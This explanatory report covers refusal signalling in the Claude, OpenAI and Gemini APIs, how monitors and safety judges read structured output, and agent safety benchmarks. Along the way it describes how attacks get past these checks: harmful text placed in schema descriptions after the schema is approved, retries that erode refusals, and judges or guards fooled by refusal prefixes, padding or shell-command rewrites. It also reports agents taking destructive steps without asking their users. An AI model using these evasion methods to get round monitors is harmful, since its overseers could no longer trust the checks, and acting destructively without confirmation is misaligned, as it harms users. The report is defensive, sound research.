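Claude's "refusal" stop reason mainly indicates that a separate classifier stopped the response. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, these classifiers check the output as Claude writes it and end the response if they detect a policy violation. When Claude itself declines, it replies in ordinary text, and input that fails validation produces an error code. Anthropic's structured-outputs guide seems to describe a broader rule, in which any safety refusal by Claude sets the stop reason and takes precedence over the schema. It is unclear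 from the two accounts whether Claude can depart from a schema to refuse when no classifier intervenes. Developers who rely on Claude being able to do so should test it.

Each classifier refusal normally comes with a policy category. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and a general category. It warns that legitimate work can trigger most of these. Anthropic's billing rules are a rough guide to how reliable the categories are. Anthropic charges for refusals that arrive before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives, and these don't include the cyber and general categories.

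Some refusals have little to do with harm. A schema field that asks for step-by-step reasoning can trigger a refusal in Anthropic's reasoning category. One of the example schemas that OpenAI published at launch has such a field, so a developer who moved that schema to Anthropic's service could start seeing refusals of harmless requests.

If a filter blocks a prompt, Google's Gemini API returns the reason for the block and no answer. If a filter blocks the answer, the API returns a finish reason such as `SAFETY` but no content. Google's *Generate content with the Gemini API* lists no finish reason for a refusal that the model writes itself.

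| Event | OpenAI | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model declines | Text in the `refusal` field | Ordinary text, or possibly the stop reason `refusal` | No dedicated value |
| A safety filter stops the answer | `content_filter`, possibly with partial JSON | `refusal`, with empty or partial content | `SAFETY` or a similar value, with no content |
| The answer reaches the length limit | `length` | `max_tokens` | `MAX_TOKENS` |

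The absence of a safety stop means little if the filters are off. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the jailbreak classifier and the adjustable filters for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. Developers who turn the filters on receive separate scores for how likely the content is to be harmful and how severe the harm would be. One setting returns these scores without blocking anything, which would suit a monitor, but Google restricts access to it.

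### Partial output and hidden refusals

A Claude refusal can arrive after part of the answer, and Anthropic tells developers to discard that partial answer, which is difficult if the application has already used it. OpenAI promotes streaming as a way to handle function arguments as soon as they are available, and Google's streamed pieces are valid partial JSON. An application that acts on the first few fields could therefore send a message or change a record before a filter stops the rest. Software that takes consequential actions should wait for the final status value before acting.

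Ordinary error monitoring also misses refusals. Anthropic returns them with an HTTP success code and counts a refused item in a batch job as "succeeded". In its hosted agent service, a refused turn can have the same stop reason as a normal ending, so developers have to check a second field.

Automatic fallback makes refusals even harder to detect. A developer can have Anthropic pass a declined request to another Claude model. If that model answers, the reply normally ends with the ordinary stop reason, and the refusal appears only in a marker inside the content and in a record of the attempts. For about the next hour, the service may send new turns of the conversation straight to the fallback model. Those replies have no marker because no model declined the turn, but the record still shows that a fallback model answered.

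Refusal counts can also be too high. Anthropic warns that a conversation will keep producing refusals until the developer removes or rephrases the turn that caused the first one. Ten refusals in one conversation may therefore come from a single request, so a monitor should count the conversations that contain refusals as well as the refusals themselves.

### Refusals and harm inside valid output

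Suppose an application asks a model to summarise customer complaints and receives `{"summary": "I can't help with that."}`. The JSON matches the schema, so the application may store the sentence as the customer's complaint. The refusal field is empty and the finish reason is normal, so only a check of the summary text would reveal the refusal.

Empty values are even harder to interpret. If a developer follows OpenAI's advice to have the model return them for unsuitable input, an empty list of participants could mean that the text named nobody, that it was unrelated to the task, or that the model declined.

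An empty reply may be a technical fault, so a monitor should not count every one as a refusal. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes empty replies that Claude sometimes gives after a tool returns its result, because it treats its turn as complete. In a forum post titled *Gemini 3.0/2.5 API returns HTTP 200 with empty content*, a developer describes replies with a normal finish reason and no text, even though the model had used about 1,500 tokens, apparently all for reasoning. The developer suspected a fault in the model or the software, not a refusal, though one report does not show how common the problem is.

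Evasive answers can look even more normal. GPT-5's `pass` statements and CodeShield's decoy programs would get through any syntax check. A harmful answer would too, because a text field can hold any text, including dangerous instructions.

Developers can make refusals easier to find by including a way to record them in the schema, such as a required status field with the values "answered", "declined" and "no data". This field should come first so that the model must choose a status before writing the content. OpenAI produces fields in schema order, and Anthropic puts required fields before optional ones. OpenAI doesn't allow a choice between two structures at the top level of a schema, but a field within the schema can contain either the data or a reason for declining.

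A status field will probably help some models more than others, as Chen and colleagues' refusal option for multiple-choice questions did. The model can choose the wrong status, so a monitor should still check a sample of the responses marked "answered".

### What other cues show

Nearly all valid JSON comes from ordinary software use, so valid formatting is not evidence that a request was harmful. Other cues are more informative to a monitor, but each is evidence of something different and also has harmless causes.

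| Cue | What it shows | Common harmless causes |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual schema | The customer asked for an odd structure or supplied long fixed text | Large forms, automatically generated schemas |
| Parsing failure | The answer broke off or did not follow the format | Length limits, software faults |
| Text that disagrees with the action | The model's words do not match its tool call | An example call, a change of course after reading the data |
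| Forbidden arguments | The model attempted something that a rule prohibits | Authorised users, rules that are too broad |

**Unusual schemas.** A provider can check a schema before the model writes anything. Fixed values are the most informative part, because legitimate schemas mostly use them for short labels such as "F" and "C", while an attacker may use them for whole sentences. OpenAI allows up to 120,000 characters of field names and fixed values in one schema, enough for roughly 20,000 English words. Running a safety classifier on the schema stopped most fixed-text attacks in the tests described earlier, but it would not flag CodeSpear's ordinary Python grammar.

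A provider could save effort by checking a schema only when it compiles one, but it could then miss later changes. Anthropic compiles each new schema into a grammar and stores the result for 24 hours after its last use. Changing only a description does not trigger a new compilation, so an attacker could get a harmless schema approved and then add harmful text to a description. Cisco's sample attack put the opening words of its answers in a description, so descriptions are a realistic place to look for harmful text.

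**Parsing failures.** When the prompt only requests JSON, a reply in prose may well be a refusal. When the decoder enforces the schema, a failure more often means that something interrupted the answer, and the status value usually identifies the cause. Some failures are trivial. Anthropic notes that Claude may capitalise a fixed value differently from the schema, which a strict validator would reject. If the prompt doesn't ask for JSON, an OpenAI model in JSON mode may keep producing whitespace until it reaches the length limit.

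Software that retries after every parsing failure can weaken a model's refusals. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in prose 80% of the time, independently on each attempt. An application that treats each refusal as broken JSON and allows three attempts would get a compliant answer 49% of the time instead of 20%. It should check for a refusal before retrying. Anthropic's agent software returns a separate error, which includes the last reply's stop reason, when it runs out of retries for structured output. A cluster of these errors would be worth investigating.

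The GAP benchmark uses fixed rules to detect when a model's text contradicts its action, and a developer can do the same with ordinary logs. A contradiction shows that the text is an unreliable account of what the model did, but the action itself may be harmless. Automatic fallback can also produce an innocent contradiction. When a classifier interrupts a streamed Claude reply, the fallback model continues from the partial text, so one reply can contain words from one model and a tool call from another. The reply can also contain an abandoned tool call from the interrupted model, which Anthropic tells developers to drop before the next turn. A monitor therefore has to read the marker that separates the two models' output and check whether the application ran the call.

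**Forbidden arguments** are the closest of the four cues to the harm, because they concern what the model tried to do. This cue works only if someone anticipated the harm and wrote a suitable rule. If the limit is simple, the developer can often build it into the schema and prevent the call. For instance, OpenAI's "orders" schema keeps the model from using that tool to query the customers table. OpenAI's current schema language also allows a maximum value for a number, which could cap a bank transfer at $1,000. Anthropic's does not, so the application would have to check the amount itself. Neither company's schema can check whether the customer asking for the transfer owns the account.

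### How often an alarm is right

Even a fairly accurate rule produces mostly false alarms when harmful runs are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 agent runs are harmful and that a rule on tool arguments catches 54% of them. Suppose also that it fires on between 1.4% and 3.4% of harmless runs, the range of false alarms that *Behavior Beyond Text* reported for its rules. The expected number of true alarms is

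$$10 \times 0.54 = 5.4,$$

and the expected number of false alarms is between

$$9{,}990 \times 0.014 \approx 140 \quad\text{and}\quad 9{,}990 \times 0.034 \approx 340.$$

Only 1.6% to 3.7% of alarms would be correct, or between one in 64 and one in 27.

The 54% is a rough stand-in for a detection rate. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, the rules flagged Qwen3-14B's calls on about 54% of harmful requests, but many of the other requests probably ended safely, so they were not necessarily misses. The share of harmful runs is also an assumption, and it matters more than the exact detection rate. On a benchmark where half the requests are harmful, the same rule's alarms would be correct 94% to 97% of the time. A developer who saw only that figure could badly overestimate how well the rule would work with real customers.

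The rule is unsuitable for automatically suspending accounts because nearly all the suspended customers would be innocent. It could still help choose which runs to review. A person or a second model would read the 145 to 345 flagged runs and find about five of the ten harmful ones, whereas a random sample of the same size would usually contain none. About 4.6 harmful runs would remain among those without an alarm, so the absence of an alarm would only halve the risk that a run is harmful, from 0.1% to about 0.05%.

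### Combining cues

A second cue can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose a check for contradictions between text and action fires on 60% of harmful runs and 5% of harmless ones. The numbers below assume that the monitor raises an alarm only when both cues fire and that the cues are independent in the sense explained later.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Harmful runs caught, of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
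|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden arguments alone | 5.4 | 140–340 | 1.6–3.7% |
| Both cues | 3.2 | 7–17 | 16–32% |
| Either cue | 8.2 | 632–822 | 1.0–1.3% |

Requiring both cues makes alarms about ten times as trustworthy but misses more harmful runs. Accepting either cue catches most harmful runs but creates far more work. A developer could, for instance, send every run with at least one cue to an automated judge and those with both to a person.

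If $H$ means that a run is harmful and $A$ and $B$ are the two cues, the calculation multiplies the initial odds of harm by the strength of each cue:

$$\frac{P(H \mid A,B)}{P(\bar H \mid A,B)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\bar H)} \times \frac{P(A \mid H)}{P(A \mid \bar H)} \times \frac{P(B \mid H)}{P(B \mid \bar H)}.$$

This is valid if one cue firing does not change the probability of the other within the harmful runs or within the harmless runs.

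Real cues will often violate this assumption because one harmless circumstance can set off several of them. A hospital's records assistant might have an unusually large schema, make calls for protected data, and write cautious remarks about privacy, all while doing its authorised work. If half of the harmless runs with a forbidden argument also showed a contradiction, instead of 5%, the combined rule would produce 70 to 170 false alarms. Only 1.9% to 4.4% of its alarms would be correct, which is hardly better than the first rule alone.

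Developers should measure how often cues fire together on their own harmless traffic before multiplying the cues' probabilities. The overlap is harder to measure on harmful runs, which are rare, and test attacks may not resemble real ones. An attacker who learns about the monitor can also make the cues dependent on one another in a new way, by choosing attacks that avoid all of them at once.

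## What safety tests of structured outputs measure and miss

Developers can interpret a monitor's alarms more easily when they know how often the underlying model misbehaves, and they usually get that rate from published safety tests. Most of these tests use a language model as the judge. If the judge makes different mistakes on JSON than on prose, the results can show a format effect that does not exist or miss one that does. Tests of agents must also detect harmful actions that are not evident from the text.

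### Judges react to style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open safety judges on 100 answers, half of them harmful. A language model rewrote each answer as a bullet list, a news report or a story. People who labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels matched those labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had hardly changed which answers were harmful. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each judge missed.

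| Judge | Original | Bullet list | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

Bullet lists raised the overall accuracy of all four judges by one or two answers in 100. Of the three styles, lists most resemble what a developer might require, so this result is mildly reassuring. The study did not test JSON, code or tool calls.

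Another of its experiments is more worrying for structured data. The researchers put harmless answers before and after the intact harmful text. WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original answers, then missed every harmful one. Adding a long enough harmless passage at the end made HarmBench's judge miss 94% of them. A large JSON record with one harmful field among dozens of harmless ones could have a similar effect by accident, though nobody seems to have tested this.

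Rewriting a reply always leaves some doubt about whether its content changed. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) avoided this doubt by adding fixed sentences to 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals without changing a character of the original text. They also scored the original replies three times to see how often each judge's scores for the same reply differed.

Most of the eight judges changed few verdicts, but two had serious weaknesses. When a brief refusal preceded the harmful text, GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", compared with a self-disagreement rate of 0.5%. The same addition changed 8.3% of Llama Guard 4's verdicts, and a sentence presenting the reply as university course material changed 12.3%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b never changed more than 1.2%, which was within its own noise. Additions that altered only the tone,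 such as a disclaimer, changed only about 2% of the two weak judges' verdicts.

A prose answer can open with a brief refusal and then give harmful text, but an answer in an enforced schema usually can't. A judge that, like GPT-4o-mini, overlooks harmful text after a brief refusal would therefore miss some harm in the prose answers that it would count in the JSON answers, even if the model were equally harmful in both.

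Telling GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and grade only usable harmful content largely solved the problem, cutting the share of changed verdicts from 19.9% to 1.7%. The most effective addition for each weak judge changed none of its verdicts on the 17 replies about malware and hacking. This is somewhat reassuring for studies of malicious code such as CodeSpear, but 17 replies is a very small sample.

### The wording of the judge's instructions

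Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, changed only the judge's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same answers from six models to 400 HarmBench requests under 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 percentage points. Most of the difference came from small changes in phrasing. Instructions that gave the judge the same role and procedure still produced rates that differed by up to 20.1 points.

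Some results were more stable. GPT-4.1's rate changed by only 2.1 points, and DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under every set of instructions. Across the six models, the rate for requests involving copyright changed by 39.6 points and the rate for cybercrime by 3.5, probably because people can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. The study has no human labels, so it cannot show which instructions were most accurate.

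If an experiment uses the same instructions for every format, strict wording raises all the rates, so much of the error cancels when the formats are compared. Some error remains if one format produces more borderline answers than another.

The judge also had to give its verdicts in JSON under all 12 sets of instructions, and Zhang had to discard the 4.6% that software could not read. If long or code-like answers lead to more unreadable verdicts, discarding those verdicts could bias a comparison between formats.

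### The same action as JSON, code or prose

*ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) directly tests how output form affects guards, the models that approve or block an agent's tool call before it runs. The researchers took recorded actions from two agent benchmarks and rewrote each one as a Python call, a shell command (a line of text that an operating system executes) and an ordinary sentence. A program wrote the Python and shell versions, then converted them back to confirm that the tool and its arguments had not changed. The researchers also added meaningless spaces to some actions and an unused tool definition to others, to measure how much the guards' verdicts changed for reasons unrelated to the rewriting.

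The general-purpose models were mostly stable. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed no verdicts on one benchmark, and the error rates of the two leading commercial models moved by at most 3.4 points. Four of the five specialised guards became much less reliable. TS-Guard, which its developers had trained on JSON calls, wrongly blocked 7.8% of harmless actions in their original form and 29% as shell commands. Across the four guards, the increase on that benchmark ranged from 21 to 47 points. Python had a smaller effect than shell commands, and sentences had the smallest effect on the guards that could read them.

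The fifth guard, StepGuard, hardly changed its verdicts, so specialised training is not the whole explanation. Its developers had trained it on pairs of different actions in the same context, which may have taught it to ignore the notation, but five guards are too few to establish the cause. A 40-line program restored the original verdicts on these rewrites by converting each command back to its original form before the guard read it. Code that an agent writes freely would not always be so easy to convert.

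### How judge errors create or hide a format effect

Let $h$ be the true share of harmful answers, $f$ the share of harmful answers that the judge misses and $g$ the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The rate that a study reports is then

$$m = h(1-f) + (1-h)g.$$

In the test by Eiras and colleagues, half the answers were harmful. HarmBench's judge missed 12% of those and flagged 22% of the harmless ones, so its measured harm rate was 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 55%. When the same answers were rewritten as stories, it missed 36% and flagged 14%, so the measured rate fell 16 points to 39% although the content had not changed. If a study's judge had the story error rates on prose answers and the original error rates on JSON answers, JSON would appear to add 16 points of harm even if half the answers in each format were harmful.

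Judge errors can also hide a real effect. Suppose a format raises the true rate of harmful answers from 30% to 50%, and the judge has the same error rates on plain answers as on the originals, and on formatted answers as on the stories. The study would report 41.8% without the format and 39% with it, so a 20-point increase in harmful answers would appear as a small decrease.

Researchers can undo such errors if they know the judge's error rates for each format, because the first equation gives

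$$h = \frac{m-g}{1-f-g}.$$

The corrected rate is (0.55 − 0.22) / 0.66 for the original answers and (0.39 − 0.14) / 0.50 for the stories. Both equal 50%, the correct value. The correction requires human labels for a sample of answers in every format, and it becomes unstable when the judge is poor because the denominator is close to zero.

Two of the known weaknesses would exaggerate the danger of structured outputs. Some judges miss harm when prose contains a perfunctory refusal, and some guards raise false alarms when an action appears as code. Either weakness may or may not have affected a particular study of formats. GPT-4o, the judge in several of these studies, was not among the judges in *Know Thy Judge*, *Style Over Substance* or *ToolRosetta*.

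### What agent benchmarks score

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 malicious scenarios, varied to make 440 tasks that each need two to eight tools. Hand-written rules check whether the model called the right functions, in the right order and with the right arguments. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email is about the intended subject. The tools return prepared results and change nothing, so the benchmark measures what a model attempts but not the consequences.

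AgentHarm also checks all of a model's messages for refusals, because a refusal sometimes comes after several calls. It reports refusal and harm rates separately, and Cartagena and Teixeira point out that these rates do not show how often both occur in the same run. If a model refuses in half of its runs and completes the harmful task in half, both could happen in anywhere from none to half of the runs.

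AgentHarm tests malicious users, whereas *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) assumes an honest user and an attacker who hides instructions in data that a tool returns, such as an email. This attack is known as prompt injection. The benchmark combines 97 ordinary tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases, and some tasks need as many as 18 calls. Programs compare the simulated mailbox or bank account before and after the run. *AgentDojo* avoids using a language model as the judge because an injected instruction that fools the agent might also fool the judge. However, comparing states misses failed attempts, since an agent that attempts a forbidden transfer and gets an error leaves the account in the same state as an agent that never tried.

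In *Agent-SafetyBench*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2024) instead had a specially trained judge model read the complete record of each run. It agreed with human labels on 91.5% of 200 records, while GPT-4o agreed on 75.5%. The same judge was among the four specialised guards that did badly in *ToolRosetta*, where its false-alarm rate on one benchmark rose by 27 points for shell commands. Demirkiran and Ernstberger had to adapt the judge to single actions for that test, so the increase may differ when it reads whole records.

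The 16 models in *Agent-SafetyBench* behaved safely in 68.4% of cases without tools and 30.4% of cases with them. The two groups contain different requests, so the gap can't be attributed to output form alone. Many of the tool cases test carelessness, such as emailing "John" when the address book lists several people of that name. Some test whether the agent acts when it should, for instance by raising an alarm during a fire, so a missing tool call is not always a safe refusal. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) notes that the benchmark has no released check of whether the agent completed its task, and adds a helpfulness judge for the 735 cases that an agent can complete safely.

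Newer benchmarks more carefully separate what a model writes from the damage its actions cause. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 600 attack scenarios under four system prompts. In one set of runs, a judge scored only the text. In another, the models used tools in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system where programs could detect actual damage. In 291 of the 347 cases of damage, the same model had passed the text check on the same scenario.

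About 85% of all runs passed the text check, so the 84% figure is close to what we would expect if passing were unrelated to doing damage. The sandbox showed damage in 2.9% of the scenarios that passed (291 of 10,166) and 3.1% of those that failed (56 of 1,834). A model's text result for a scenario was therefore almost useless for predicting whether it would do damage in that scenario. The text check was still of some use for comparing models, because without added safety instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest rate on both measures and Kimi K2.5 the highest. The two sets of runs differed in their prompts as well as in the tools, which limits what we can conclude about output form.

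Even a test that checks the effects of a model's actions can reward the wrong behaviour. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used ranking of how well models use tools, checks the state of a simulated service after each turn and ignores the steps the model took to reach it. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, found that 322 of 734 reference solutions in the leaderboard's basic category delete something, send a message or take another destructive step without asking the user. A model fails if it asks first, because the simulated user never replies.

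Kovalenko and Redchych replayed recorded runs one call at a time and counted destructive actions that the task did not require. The leading model lost 14.5 points. They then added a scripted user who answers questions, but models still rarely asked for permission. No model completed more than six of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call with every such call confirmed. All the requests were harmless, so the test measures how carefully models act, not whether they refuse harmful requests.

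| Benchmark | Text | Calls | Arguments | Effects | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Refusals in any message | Yes, including order | Yes | No | Yes |
| AgentDojo | Where the task needs an answer | Only through effects | Only through effects | Yes | Yes |
| Agent-SafetyBench | Judge reads the record | Judge reads the record | Judge reads the record | As shown in the record | Yes |
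| GAP | Final message | Yes | In two of six fields | No | Yes |
| SafeClawBench | Yes, in separate runs | Mainly through effects | Mainly through effects | Yes | Limited |
| CAREFUL-Bench | Whether the model asks a question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Other recent benchmarks cover a wider range of tasks. Cartagena and Teixeira list ToolSafety, which has 14,290 examples of direct, indirect and multi-step tool use, and SafePro, which covers nine sectors of the US economy. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, a prompt-injection benchmark with longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful, so an agent cannot pass by ignoring them all.

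A safety benchmark can have many tasks and still have poor coverage. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) turned the unsafe cases in AgentHarm, Agent-SafetyBench and ToolSafety into short safety rules, gave these to an agent, and generated new scenarios with the same tools. More than 20% of the new scenarios still led to unsafe behaviour, which they interpret as a gap in the benchmarks. Agents may have caused some of these failures by disregarding a relevant rule, since the main tests used small models such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

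None of the benchmarks in the table tests a model on the same harmful request across prose, JSON, code and tool-call outputs, so they can show that an agent is unsafe, but not how much the output format contributed.

### What system cards report

System cards, the safety reports developers publish on new models, could fill the gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes separate tests of difficult conversations, agents, jailbreaks and prompt injection. The agent tests score a model's actions as well as its final response, and include chats in which the model can act through connected plugins. OpenAI runs its conversation and jailbreak tests without the filters that protect the deployed product, so the results describe the model itself.

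OpenAI has also retired two older injection tests, called "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models nearly always pass them. On the tests that replaced them, resistance to instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. These figures measure resistance to attacks by third parties, not refusal of a user's harmful request.

The summaries in Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 similarly divide results into single messages, longer conversations and agents. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but refused malicious coding and computer-use tasks about as often. Safety in chat and safety in agents can evidently change separately between models.

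Neither company's results summary includes a refusal rate for requests that ask for JSON or for outputs with an enforced schema, and neither compares the same requests with and without tools. A customer who enforces a schema cannot tell from these summaries whether the published refusal rates apply to their product.

### A test that separates the causes

A better test would start with 200 harmful requests that make sense in every output form. A fraudulent message, for example, can be plain text, a field in a record, the output of a program or the argument of a function that sends email. Each request would have a harmless counterpart on the same subject. The wording of each request would stay the same across formats, and a separate sentence would specify the format. Prompts for prose would also include a format sentence, asking for ordinary paragraphs, so that the prompts differ as little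 as possible.

| Condition | What the decoder enforces | How the model can decline |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | Nothing | In prose |
| Prose, run again | Nothing | In prose |
| JSON requested | Nothing | In prose or in a text field |
| JSON enforced | The schema | In a text field |
| JSON enforced, with a "declined" value | The schema | With that value or in a text field |
| Python requested | Nothing | In prose or in a program |
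| Python enforced | Python's grammar | In a comment or a harmless program |
| Tool call optional | Nothing | In prose, without a call |
| Tool call required | A call to the tool | With harmless arguments |

With 400 requests and nine conditions, one model needs 3,600 runs. Each comparison between conditions then has a specific meaning.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Prose and its repeat | Random variation between runs |
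| Requested format and prose | The format instruction |
| Enforced format and requested format | The decoder, including the loss of any text around the answer |
| JSON with and without "declined" | An explicit way to decline |
| Required and optional tool call | The obligation to act |
| Harmful requests and their harmless counterparts | Caution, as opposed to inability or a general reluctance to use the format |

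Comparing an optional tool call with requested JSON would also be informative but less controlled, because a tool definition adds its own text to the prompt.

Two hundred pairs may seem more than necessary, but small tests can detect only large effects. If a format turns a share $a$ of safe results into harmful ones and a share $b$ of harmful results into safe ones, out of $n$ requests, the standard error of the difference is

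$$\sqrt{\frac{a+b-(a-b)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose the answers to 20% of the requests become harmful and the answers to 5% become safe, a net increase of 15 points in harmful answers. With 200 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 22 points. With 50, it runs from about 2 to 28, which is too wide to reliably tell a trivial effect from an alarming one. Testing new requests adds more information than rerunning old ones, so the design repeats only the prose condition.

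For each run, researchers should record whether and where the model declined, whether the content was harmful, which calls the model attempted and with what arguments, and what changed in the sandbox. They should count attempts even if the software blocks them. Separate scores would distinguish a model that refuses in text but acts anyway from one that tries to act and fails.

The judge needs its own test. A program could copy 100 prose answers verbatim into the text field of a JSON object and have the judge evaluate both versions. Any difference between the verdicts beyond the judge's normal inconsistency would be an error caused by the format. Rewriting some answers as lists and adding disclaimers to others would test for known weaknesses. Such checks are cheap, and all the model calls for *Style Over Substance* cost less than $10.

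People would also label 50 answers from each of the eight distinct conditions, 400 in total, without seeing the judge's verdicts. In a check of the same size by Nawal and colleagues, the judge's verdicts matched a human annotator's 86% of the time. Agreement should be reported for each format, because a high average can hide low agreement on JSON. Fifty labels would probably reveal a judge that misses a third of the harmful JSON answers, but not one that is slightly worse on JSON than on prose.

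A smaller second grid can cover multi-step tasks, using 50 harmless ones that each need at least three tool calls. In each run, one tool result would contain no instruction, a legitimate instruction or a malicious one, and the agent would act through either JSON calls or Python code, which makes 50 × 3 × 2 = 300 runs. A scripted user would answer requests for confirmation, so that an agent would not fail a task just because it asked before acting.

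Comparing runs with malicious instructions to runs with none would measure the injection's effect, and doing so separately for JSON and Python would show whether the format of an agent's actions changes its resistance. The legitimate instructions would expose agents that stay safe by ignoring all tool results. Another 100 runs would give the agent each malicious goal directly, once in each format. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a similar check in AgentDojo that shows whether an attack can succeed when the agent receives it as an ordinary task. Without these runs, an agent that lacks the skill to carry out an attack in Python would appear to have resisted it. The two grids together need 4,000 runs per model.
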